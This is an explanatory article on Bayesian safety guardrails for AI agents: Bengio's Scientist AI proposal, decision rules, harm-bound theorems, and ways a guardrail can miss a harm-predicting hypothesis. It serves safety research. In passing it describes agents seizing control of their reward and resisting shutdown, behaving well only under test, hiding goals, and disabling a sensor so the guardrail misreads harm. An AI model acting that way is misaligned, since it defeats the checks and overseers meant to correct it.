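# Missed hypotheses in Bayesian AI safety guardrails

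## What is a Bayesian guardrail, and how does it decide?

A Bayesian guardrail is a safety check on an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in the world, for example by running software, sending messages or operating equipment. Before each proposed action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. It is called Bayesian because it bases the estimate on several competing accounts of how the world works, each weighted according to the evidence, rather than on a single best guess. Much of the research comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, and from collaborators at several universities.

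Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour by testing a system before they release it. Bengio calls such tests spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. They can reveal problems, but passing them does not prove that a system is safe. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things that the testers did not think of, and a capable system may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Testers also cannot try every possible input. A guardrail has the narrower job of assessing one action, in one situation, just before the action happens.

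### Hypotheses, evidence and harm

A hypothesis here is a possible account of how the world produces the data and what actions lead to. Many of the research papers call this a "theory". For example, an AI system that runs a town's waterworks might propose adding a chemical to the reservoir to kill algae. Under hypothesis A, the chemical breaks down within days. Under hypothesis B, it lingers for weeks but rarely reaches an unsafe concentration. Under hypothesis C, it bursts the algae cells, which release toxins into the drinking water.

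Each hypothesis begins with a prior probability, which expresses how plausible it is before anyone looks at the data. It also has a likelihood, the probability it gives to the data that people actually observed (here, the records of earlier treatments). Multiplying the two gives a score. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

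posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks down quickly | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B: lingers | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| C: algae release toxins | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

C has the same prior probability as B. The treatment records are a third as likely under C as under B, so C's posterior probability is a third of B's, but still 10%.

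The last column gives each hypothesis's probability of harm, a yes-or-no event that here means the water becomes unsafe to drink. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm this way so that its method can work with many different definitions of harm. (An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions.) The definition may even be vague. Two hypotheses can include the same chemistry but different definitions of unsafe water, and the posterior then covers uncertainty about the definition as well as the facts.

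### The Scientist AI proposal

Somebody, or something, has to supply the hypotheses and their weights. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI to do this. The proposal was motivated by a worry about agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. Companies train agents largely by two methods, and the paper identifies a danger in each. A system that learns to maximize a reward may do best by seizing control of whatever issues the reward and then making sure that nobody can switch it off. A system that learns by imitating people may also pick up human deceit and the human drive for self-preservation.

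The Scientist AI proposal separates prediction from action. In the proposal's analysis, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals, all together. A chess program has the goal of winning, whereas a classifier fitted only to observed data doesn't favour any outcome. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and almost no means of acting, since its only output would be probabilities. However, people act on predictions, so even a pure predictor can affect events, and the proposal discusses at length how goals might re-emerge.

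In this design, a world model generates hypotheses that explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The prior favours simple hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. The system would also treat "someone wrote that X" and "X is true" as separate statements. This matters for a predictor that learns mostly from human text, because people write many false things.

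Used as a guardrail, Scientist AI would screen the actions of another AI. Suppose the waterworks system proposes its chemical and the operators have told it never to endanger the public. Scientist AI would first generate the plausible readings of that instruction. It would then estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if the estimate exceeded the threshold. After a rejection, a person or a simpler AI with tighter limits on what it can do could make the decision. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a cleverer agent could find ways around it. They leave open whether the guardrail would be fully safe against an agent that hides its goals.

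Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it began with $40 million from philanthropic backers and was incubated by Mila, Quebec's AI institute. LawZero first aims to build a guardrail tool that attaches to existing commercial models, and might later build a wholly new model, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. Two months later, LawZero (2026) reported a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. So far it has produced only research, including a formal argument that training is very unlikely to give such a predictor hidden goals, summarized in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has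 no Hidden Agenda* (2026). As of November 2026, Be Giant reported, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Sampling in place of listing

Anyone can work out the posterior for three hypotheses by hand, but a system that reasons about the real world has to consider many more. The sum in the formula runs over every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no details each one can specify. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it has rained, but saying how probable rain is if the grass is wet requires weighing every other kind of weather, as well as causes nobody mentioned, such as a sprinkler.

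A computer can often calculate prior times likelihood for one hypothesis at a time. This gives the posterior up to a common factor, which is enough to start a sampler. A sampler is a program that draws hypotheses, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability, so that B in the reservoir example would turn up in about 30 draws out of 100. The traditional samplers, Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, move from one hypothesis to the next by small random changes and can need very long runs for every new problem. An amortized sampler uses a neural network that researchers train once, in advance. The training takes a lot of computation, but each draw afterwards is fast.

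A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is an amortized sampler of this kind. Jain, Deleu and colleagues explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) that it builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule from fragments or a causal diagram from arrows. Each finished object *h* has a score *R*(*h*), the "reward", and the network learns to produce objects with probability proportional to their rewards. It learns a sampling probability π(*h*) together with an estimate *S* of the unknown sum of all rewards. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between log(π(*h*) × *S*) and log *R*(*h*). If the difference reaches zero for every object, π(*h*) equals *R*(*h*) ÷ *S*. When the reward is set to prior times likelihood, that ratio is exactly the posterior, obtained without calculating the sum beforehand.

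In practice training stops well short of that ideal, and the shape of the posterior affects how far short. Bengio and colleagues picture the space of hypotheses as a landscape in which altitude stands for posterior probability. Each mountain is a mode, meaning a group of similar, probable hypotheses separated from other such groups by improbable ones. In the reservoir example, A and B might lie on one mountain, since both describe a chemical that fades sooner or later. C would lie on another, because no series of small, plausible changes turns a fading chemical into dying algae that leak toxins. Training a sampler is like looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. A network can use the pattern of mountains already found to guess where others lie, which traditional samplers cannot do, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. Bengio and colleagues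 noted in 2025 that researchers had so far tried these methods only on specialized problems with short hypotheses, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale them further.

### Three decision rules

A guardrail needs a rule for combining its hypotheses, weights and harm probabilities. The Scientist AI proposal does not settle on one. In some passages the guardrail averages over hypotheses, and in others it rejects an action that looks harmful under at least one reasonable reading of the safety goals. The 2024 oracle paper addresses this choice directly.

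Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise humans. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm predictions gives each member an equal vote, which works well if most members happen to agree with the one who is right. Suppose, though, that nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.05. The average is 0.0059, so a committee with a threshold of 0.01 approves the action. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the committee has accepted a risk five times its threshold.

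The weighted average, 0.0059, is the right probability of harm for someone who trusts the weights, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the probability under the true hypothesis. Using the highest estimate from any hypothesis does provide a guarantee, because that estimate can't be lower than the true hypothesis's estimate as long as the true hypothesis is included. However, a guardrail that let every far-fetched hypothesis block an action would block nearly everything. The cautious rules in the paper therefore limit the influence of improbable hypotheses, and its theorems support these rules under stated assumptions about the data and the prior.

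The *averaging rule* multiplies each hypothesis's harm probability by its posterior and adds up the results. For the reservoir, this gives 0.0006 from A, 0.0009 from B and 0.06 from C. The total is 0.0615, nearly all of it from C. This exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail rejects the chemical.

The *posterior-times-harm rule* compares the same three products instead of adding them. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product and returns that hypothesis's harm probability, without the posterior weight. C has the largest product, so the rule returns 0.60 and the guardrail again rejects. The rule is meant to select a hypothesis that is cautious but still plausible, since a large product requires both some harm probability and some posterior weight.

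The *credible-set rule* first discards hypotheses that are too improbable, then takes the highest harm probability among the rest, which form the credible set. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, A qualifies because the top hypothesis always does. B needs at least 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and has 0.30. C needs at least 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05 and has 0.10. All three are in the set, and the highest harm probability among them is 0.60, so the guardrail rejects.

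Whether all three rules agree depends on C's posterior. Suppose further data weakened C while A and B kept their two-to-one proportions. The credible-set rule would drop C and approve the chemical once C's posterior fell below 0.05. The averaging rule would reject the chemical until C's posterior fell to about 0.014. The posterior-times-harm rule would reject it until about 0.0017, when B would have the larger product and the rule would return B's low estimate of 0.003. So the credible-set rule is not always more cautious than the others, even though it takes a maximum. With α at 0.05, the set can hold at most twenty equally probable hypotheses, so if only one of a hundred such hypotheses predicted harm, the set could easily exclude it. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses and makes the rule stricter. Bengio and colleagues also warn that approximating the set is much harder than approximating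 the posterior alone.

They compared the three rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever gives a noisy reward, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion, which counts as harm and ends the game. Ten hidden on-or-off values determine the average rewards, giving 1,024 hypotheses, few enough to compute exact posteriors without a learned sampler. Over 10,000 games, the averaging rule prevented every explosion when the threshold was strict and allowed many when it was loose. The credible-set rule's results depended heavily on α. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. At intermediate values it performed much like the averaging rule, slightly better in some settings and slightly worse in others.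 The posterior-times-harm rule was about as cautious as the credible-set rule with a small α.

For comparison, the researchers ran a guardrail that was given the true hypothesis. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent still died often. The threshold limits the risk of each action separately, so the total risk can grow with every action. If each of 25 actions has a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93 percent.

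## What has been proved about these guardrails, and on what conditions?

The theorems behind the cautious rules compare the probability of harm that the guardrail reports for an action with the true probability, which is the one the true hypothesis gives for the same action in the same situation. Nobody knows the true probability, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues, who presented their oracle paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, proved that under certain conditions the true probability is no higher than the reported one. Under those conditions, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 could approve an action for which it reports 0.008.

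The proofs treat independent data separately from data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. In both cases, they assume that the guardrail has the exact posterior and that the true hypothesis is on its list with a prior probability above zero.

### Independent data

Bengio and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that when observations are independent, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as observations accumulate. From some point on, the true hypothesis is always the most probable one. Observations are independent here if they all come from the same unchanging source and none of them affects the next, like repeated rolls of a die.

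The reservoir example shows why. Suppose that C is true, and that the earlier treatments used small doses. C gives each of them a 0.3 probability of leaving a trace of toxin, while A and B give 0.1. Each trace multiplies the odds of C against A by 3. Each clean result multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Clean results are more common, but they move the odds much less. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by

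0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.154

per treatment. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts data that come from the truth. It is above zero for every hypothesis that predicts the data differently from the truth, so the odds drift towards the truth. After 50 more treatments they would typically have grown about two-thousandfold, which would take C from 1-to-6 against A to roughly 360-to-1 in its favour.

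That argument deals with one rival at a time, and the list may contain infinitely many. The proof therefore uses a 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob. Under this theorem, if the true hypothesis were drawn at random from the prior, the posterior would converge on it, except perhaps for a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero. When the hypotheses are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a hypothesis with a prior above zero can't belong to that set.

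The harm bound, Proposition 3.3, concerns the posterior-times-harm rule and takes two steps. Call the hypothesis that the rule picks "chosen". Once the truth has the highest posterior,

posterior(true) × harm(chosen) ≥ posterior(chosen) × harm(chosen) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true)

The left-hand inequality holds because no hypothesis has a higher posterior than the true hypothesis. The right-hand one holds because the rule chooses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm. Dividing both ends by posterior(true) gives harm(chosen) ≥ harm(true).

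The guarantee is limited because it applies only once the truth has the highest posterior. The proposition shows that this will happen but not when, and the data don't reveal whether it has happened yet. Before then, the rule can badly underestimate the risk. If C is true but unlucky data have pushed its posterior below about 0.0017, the rule returns B's estimate of 0.003 when the true probability of harm is 0.60. Bengio and colleagues note that further assumptions would give a rate of convergence, but they don't work one out for the guardrail. Once the truth has nearly all the posterior, the averaging rule is also nearly right, so the theorem covers the cautious rule mainly in cases where it is least needed.

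Independence is also unrealistic for a guardrail. An agent chooses its next action based on earlier results, so its new data depend on its earlier data.

### Dependent data

When observations can depend on one another, a hypothesis has to give probabilities to whole sequences of them. Two hypotheses may then disagree about the first few observations and agree about everything afterwards, so further data won't separate them. The true hypothesis may therefore never become the most probable one, but Bengio and colleagues prove that its posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall very far.

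The proof tracks *W*, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. Suppose again that C is true and has a posterior of 0.10, so *W* is 10. If the next treatment leaves a trace of toxin, C's posterior rises to 0.25 and *W* falls to 4. If it leaves none, C's posterior falls to about 0.08 and *W* rises to about 12.57. Since C is true, a trace has probability 0.3, so the expected value of *W* after the treatment is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12.57 = 10, the same as before it.

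The same is true for any set of hypotheses. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's posterior by the probability the truth gave that observation, then divides it by the average probability all the hypotheses gave it, weighted by their posteriors. *W* is multiplied by the inverse of that ratio. To find the expected value of this inverse, we multiply its value for each possible observation by the truth's probability for that observation, then add the results. The truth's probability cancels, leaving only the weighted averages, which add up to at most 1. *W* therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale (Lemma 4.1).

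By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a supermartingale that can't go below zero has at most a 1/*k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a share that gains nothing on average had more than a 1-in-20 chance of someday reaching twenty times its price, an investor could buy it, sell it if it reached that price, and make a profit on average, which contradicts the premise.

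*W* reaches twenty times its starting value exactly when the truth's posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior. The probability that this ever happens is therefore at most 0.05. For any δ between 0 and 1, the truth's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.2). This guarantee covers the whole run, however long. For C, with a prior of 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.0125.

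No general proof could raise this floor by much. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses in which the first observation, either 0 or 1, is 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under its rival. Both hypotheses then predict fair coin flips. If δ is 0.05 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, a first observation of 1 lowers its posterior to about 0.0005, very close to the floor. The posterior never recovers, because all later observations are equally likely under both hypotheses.

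Proposition 4.3 gives one of two ways to turn the floor into a bound on harm. It takes the largest product of posterior and harm probability, as in the posterior-times-harm rule, and divides it by δ times the truth's prior. As long as the floor holds, the result is at least the true probability of harm, because the truth's own product divided by the same number is at least that high. But the bound is often too high to be useful. For the reservoir, the largest product is 0.06, and dividing it by 0.0125 gives 4.8, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

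The credible set does better. A posterior of α or more is always enough for a place in it, because the combined posterior that α multiplies is at most 1. If

α < δ × prior(true)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never drops low enough to put it out of the set (Proposition 4.4). And if the truth is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set can't be lower than the truth's. This is Proposition 4.5, the main result. It holds at every time and for every action at once, with a total probability of failure of at most δ.

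### How small α has to be

If there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal priors, as in the exploding-lever game, each prior is about 0.00098. With a δ of 0.05, α then has to be below about 0.00005. At the start, all 1,024 hypotheses are in the credible set, and the guardrail uses the highest harm probability that any of them gives. A hypothesis drops out only when its posterior has fallen to roughly a twentieth of its prior. The reservoir example used a much larger α, 0.05. C's prior is 0.25, so if C is true, that α guarantees only about an 80 percent chance that C stays in the set.

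The choice of δ matters as much as the threshold. An approved action can cause harm even if the bound holds, because the threshold permits some risk, or it can cause harm because the bound fails. With a threshold of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that the probability that the guardrail approves a given action and harm follows is at most 0.06, the sum of the two. Lowering this limit to 0.011 with the same threshold requires a δ of 0.001, which with 1,024 hypotheses means an α of just under one in a million.

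More detailed hypotheses require a far smaller α. Under the prior in the Scientist AI proposal, which halves with each extra bit, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down (about a dozen characters of text) has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For δ = 0.05, α would then have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². A detailed account of the world would be much longer, so α would have to be smaller still.

The credible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which uses it for a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator. For each possible action, the program takes the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to the demonstrator choosing it. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and the program uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator for help. The paper includes a toy example about restaurant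 recommendations for fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help an average of about 487 times per run and never lost a client.

Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the true model, but say they have no general guidance on estimating that prior. As a partial solution, they suggest that the program first watch the demonstrator for a while and then use its posterior as the new prior. The true model's probability will often have risen a great deal by then, but it will have risen little if most of the models make nearly the same predictions during that period. A guardrail could start from a large body of data in the same way, but ordinary data barely distinguish hypotheses that differ only about a rare kind of harm.

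### What the exploding-lever game tested

In the game, each of the ten levers has ten on-or-off features that the agent can see. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that are on and whose matching hidden values are also on. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Bengio and colleagues set the explosion level at roughly the reward that the best lever gives on average across games. A lever whose average reward equals that level explodes half the time. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intended this as a small model of the conflict between profit and safety. The agent picks levers at random but favours those it expects to give higher rewards. The guardrail removes the levers it rejects, and if it rejects all ten, the game ends.

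Raising α led to more explosions but, up to a point, also let the agent pull levers with higher rewards. At a threshold of 0.1, the loosest guardrails, with α close to 1, allowed so many early explosions that rewards fell as well. A guardrail given the true hypothesis came close to zero explosions at strict thresholds, and at loose ones it generally let the agent get more reward than the averaging rule did. The experiment did not meet the conditions of the theorem for the posterior-times-harm rule, because the agent's choices made the data dependent and different hidden values could produce identical rewards.

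Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the bound in Proposition 4.5 held. They let an agent pull levers uniformly at random in 10,000 games, with no guardrail and no explosions to cut the games short. They then compared the highest harm probability in the credible set with the true harm probability. With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the proposition guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. When α is above about 0.001, this value is negative, so the proposition guarantees nothing. In the simulation, the bound held considerably more often than the proposition required when α was large.

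However, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger of levers with a true harm probability of 0.5. Their good overall record came from less dangerous levers, where harm is easy to overestimate. A guardrail can therefore be right most of the time and still fail on most of the actions it is meant to stop.

The game met the two main assumptions by design, because the hidden values were always among the 1,024 possibilities and the posteriors were exact. The results show how the rules behave with exact inference over a complete list of hypotheses. They are not evidence of how a guardrail behaves when its learned sampler leaves hypotheses out.

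### The conditions outside the game

Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero. The main theorem requires it, because if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, δ times that prior is also zero, and no positive α is small enough. Cohen and colleagues call their version of the assumption infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a person never matches the person exactly.

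The assumption is especially doubtful when the world contains other capable systems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) states that realizability works only when a learner can represent more than its environment contains, and that it fails when the environment includes agents as powerful as the learner. Finding a general, natural class of hypotheses that contains its own learners is an open problem, known as the grain of truth problem. In the standard case that Bengio and colleagues describe, a hypothesis covers both how the environment works and how the agent that produced the data behaves. So a completely true hypothesis would have to include an exact account of the AI that the guardrail is checking, and of any people or other AI systems that affect the outcome.

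Countability seems a milder condition, because computer programs are countable and, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a list of all of them excludes very little in theory. But the rate at which a chemical breaks down could be any real number, so a countable list of rates must omit some. If the actual rate is missing, the list contains excellent approximations but not the rate itself. Cohen and colleagues leave this case, approximate realizability, to later research. They think it plausible that if the best approximation makes certain bad events improbable, their imitator will too.

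The theorems also assume a well-defined harm variable. Each hypothesis must assign a probability to harm, and the theorems bound the probability that the *true* hypothesis assigns. Bengio and colleagues leave the process that would supply information about harm to future work, but they describe how it could go wrong. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when the reservoir water is unsafe, while another predicts when a sensor reports that it is unsafe. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same data, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. If an AI system disables the sensor, the records fit the sensor hypothesis better, and the posterior of the true hypothesis, the one about the water, may collapse.

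With a small α, both hypotheses stay in the credible set with high probability for as long as the sensor works. If the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering. This protection ends after a successful attempt, because the data no longer come from the hypothesis that the theorem was meant to keep in the set.

### When the closest hypothesis has to stand in for the truth

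If the list of hypotheses doesn't include the true one, Bengio and colleagues suggest replacing it in Proposition 3.1 with the hypotheses that have the smallest KL divergence from it. The posterior then concentrates on those hypotheses. Statisticians have studied this situation for decades under the name of misspecification, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a general result of this kind. The fallback is for independent data, and it concerns only where the posterior concentrates, so it doesn't restore the bound on harm. At best, the guardrail's estimate is then no lower than the closest hypothesis's estimate, which may itself be far below the true value.

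The convergence has exceptions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford) constructs a more severe failure, which is possible only with an infinite list of classifiers, programs that label items yes or no. One good classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time, and all the others are wrong almost 36 percent of the time. However much data arrives, some bad classifier far down the list will by luck have made no mistakes so far. If the prior falls slowly enough along the list, that classifier overtakes the good one in probability. It then errs on new items at its usual rate, and another lucky classifier replaces it. Bayesian prediction therefore stays at an error rate of almost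 36 percent forever, even if the good classifier started with nearly all the prior probability.

A finite list has a different problem when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, because the posterior may never settle on one. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and a prior that allows only two biased coins, with heads probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. Each head favours one hypothesis and each tail favours the other by the same factor, so the log-odds follow a random walk. The posterior swings between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other infinitely often. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same kind of example, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, to show how a Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one of two equally bad hypotheses is better.

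With those probabilities, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 hypothesis by 4. After 100 flips, an ordinary result of 55 heads and 45 tails gives odds of about a million to one. Suppose the 0.2 hypothesis predicts harm from some action and the 0.8 hypothesis doesn't. Even with α at 0.00005, the hypothesis that predicts harm drops out of the credible set once heads lead by eight. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the chance of such a lead is about one in four.

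The deeper difficulty is that KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data as a whole. Harm may be a tiny part of the data, or absent from it. Suppose that the chemical is harmless in cool weather but makes the water unsafe 60 percent of the time in extreme heat, and that only one past treatment in a thousand took place in extreme heat. The guardrail has two hypotheses, both slightly wrong:

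- Hypothesis D predicts all the routine measurements correctly but puts the probability of harm in extreme heat at 0.001.
- Hypothesis E has the correct probability of harm but gives cloudy water a probability of 0.55 after each treatment, when the true figure is 0.50.

Because of its error, D loses about 3.47 units of log-probability per treatment in extreme heat, or 0.0035 averaged over all treatments. E loses 0.0050 on every treatment because of its small error about cloudiness. D is therefore closer to the truth on average, and after 10,000 treatments the odds typically favour it by about five million to one, although roughly six of those treatments will have made the water unsafe. On the next day of extreme heat, a guardrail with an α of 0.00005 has only D in its credible set, so it puts the probability of harm at 0.001 and approves an action whose true probability of harm is 0.60.

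More data of the same kind would only strengthen D's lead. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, explains that more data gradually reduce the influence of a bad prior but usually don't correct a misspecified model. It adds that which hypothesis is closest depends heavily on how each one treats rare observations, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero. If D had ruled out harm completely, a single recorded case would have eliminated D, but that helps only if the harm has already happened and somebody recorded it.

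Other measures of closeness don't remove the difficulty. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) suggests that, for several common measures, a Bayesian analysis can't be both robust and consistent when its model is certain to be somewhat wrong, at least within the classical framework for testing how sensitive conclusions are to the model. Grünwald and Langford point out that, in their classification example, adding all mixtures of the original hypotheses would make the posterior converge, but perhaps on a mixture that fits the data better and classifies worse than the best single classifier.

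Jewson describes one common adjustment, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, odds of five million to one shrink to about five to one, and E returns to the credible set. But D remains the closer hypothesis, so with enough data E drops out again. The adjustment delays the problem but also slows learning from all the data.

### Open problems in approximation and search

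Bengio and colleagues close with six open problems, three of which concern the gap between the exact posterior and what a computer can calculate. One is how to estimate the posterior efficiently. They see amortized samplers as a plausible answer, with Monte Carlo methods as a complement. Another is how to find a cautious but plausible hypothesis quickly, since the bounds require a new search for every proposed action. One suggestion is to sample at a low "temperature", a setting that concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring hypotheses. The last of the three is how to correct for a learned predictor's errors, including errors that the agent might learn to exploit. A separate problem is how to reason with partial hypotheses, which might remove the need for one hypothesis that is right about everything.

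Bengio has argued that the approach should benefit from growing computing power, because with enough of it the estimates can converge to the true posterior without unlimited data. This convergence is a limiting result, and the propositions do not quantify the error when computing power is finite. In the abstract of a seminar, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio also asked whether training the estimated posterior could itself create loopholes that make it underestimate the risk of harm.

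None of the propositions contains a term for hypotheses that the sampler misses. In the reservoir example, C has an exact posterior of 0.10 and belongs to the credible set in the theorem. If the sampler never draws C, the guardrail uses a set containing only A and B. The highest harm probability in that set is 0.003, so the guardrail approves the chemical.

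## In what ways can the hypothesis that predicts harm be missing?

The guardrail approves the reservoir chemical if the sampler never draws hypothesis C, but other faults can have the same result. The system may be unable to express C, or may give it a prior of zero. C's prior may also be so low that the credible set leaves it out. Finally, the sampler may draw a version of C that has a detail wrong and so predicts little harm. In every case the guardrail reports a low probability of harm when the true probability is 0.60, but each fault needs a different repair.

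### Four ways to lose hypothesis C

If the system's language for hypotheses covers how chemicals break down, spread and react, but has no terms for living things, the system cannot express C. Designers may also exclude hypotheses on purpose, to save computation. *Restricted Search Space Graph MCMC via Birth-Death Processes* (Greenberg, Campbell and Craiu, 2026) studies programs that sample causal diagrams, whose arrows run from causes to effects. One early program, from 2003, capped the number of direct causes a variable could have. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the cap works like a prior of zero on every diagram that breaks it. With a cap of two, the program could not produce a diagram in which the chemical, a dense bloom of algae and hot weather are all direct causes of toxic water.

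A prior above zero can still be too low. Suppose C takes 30 more bits to write down than A, because it has to describe the algae as well as the chemical. If the prior halves with every bit, C starts out about a billion times less probable than A. If C is true, each treatment raises its odds by about 17 percent on average, as in the earlier example with traces of toxin. C would then typically need about 120 treatments to enter a credible set with an α of 0.05, and about 135 to become as probable as A. A better sampler would not help C enter the set sooner, because even an exact calculation would leave it out until then. Cohen and colleagues list the need to choose α well as one of the two main weaknesses of their results, alongside realizability.

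The choice of language affects how low C's prior is. If the language has a ready-made term for toxin-producing algae, C may need only a few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an important question in their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, but they do not settle it.

The same paper separates two faults that arise in training the sampler. In one, which it calls the exploration challenge, C has a substantial posterior (0.10 in the example), but the sampler misses the whole mode, the mountain on which C lies. The network might still give C a one-in-a-billion chance, but a guardrail that takes 1,000 draws would then have only a one-in-a-million chance of drawing C. Bengio and colleagues compare this to science, where researchers may not know that a better theory exists, or where to look for it. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that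 it can at least score those. This would only partly help with C. Biologists know that some dying algae release toxins, but the system would still have to combine that fact with the particular chemical, dose and reservoir.

The paper calls the other fault the exploitation challenge. The sampler finds hypotheses close to the best one, but some of their details are slightly wrong. For example, it might draw a hypothesis C′ under which dying algae do release toxins, but the amount levels off as the dose rises. The earlier treatments used small doses, so C′ fits the records almost as well as C. But for a full dose, C′ gives a probability of harm of 0.005. If the sampler draws only A, B and C′, none of the three decision rules can return more than 0.005, and the guardrail approves the chemical.

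Bengio and colleagues think this fault may be easier to cope with, because there are established methods for estimating a trained predictor's error. A guardrail could put a confidence interval around its estimate and act on the upper end. With a threshold of 0.01, it would reject an action with an estimated risk of 0.008 if the interval reached 0.013. They call this "computational uncertainty", because more computing reduces it without new data. But a small error in a hypothesis can make a large difference to its prediction of harm, and here the predictions differ more than a hundredfold. An interval based on how much the draws differ would miss that difference if every draw near C′ had the toxin levelling off.

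### Why a restricted sampler acts like a restricted prior

A sampler that misses some hypotheses but is accurate about the rest gives the same answers as a Bayesian who gave the missed ones a prior of zero. Let S be the set of hypotheses that the sampler can reach, and P(S) their total prior. The Bayesian sets every prior outside S to zero and divides every prior inside S by P(S), so that the priors still sum to one. For a hypothesis in S, the Bayesian's posterior is

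(prior ÷ P(S)) × likelihood ÷ (sum over S of (prior ÷ P(S)) × likelihood)

P(S) divides both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the hypothesis's score (its prior times its likelihood) divided by the sum of the scores in S. An accurate sampler confined to S draws the hypothesis with that probability.

In the reservoir example, a sampler that misses C draws A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A Bayesian who starts with priors of 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C gets the same posterior, since A and B predict the records equally well. Both get an average probability of harm of about 0.0017 and approve the chemical.

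Greenberg and colleagues describe a practical example of this. To save time, some programs first use quick statistical tests to decide which arrows a causal diagram may contain, then sample only diagrams made of those arrows. In their analysis, this amounts to using a prior that gives every other diagram zero probability. The restriction causes no error if the original prior already did the same. Otherwise, the error depends on how much posterior probability the excluded diagrams would have had and how much they disagree with the included ones.

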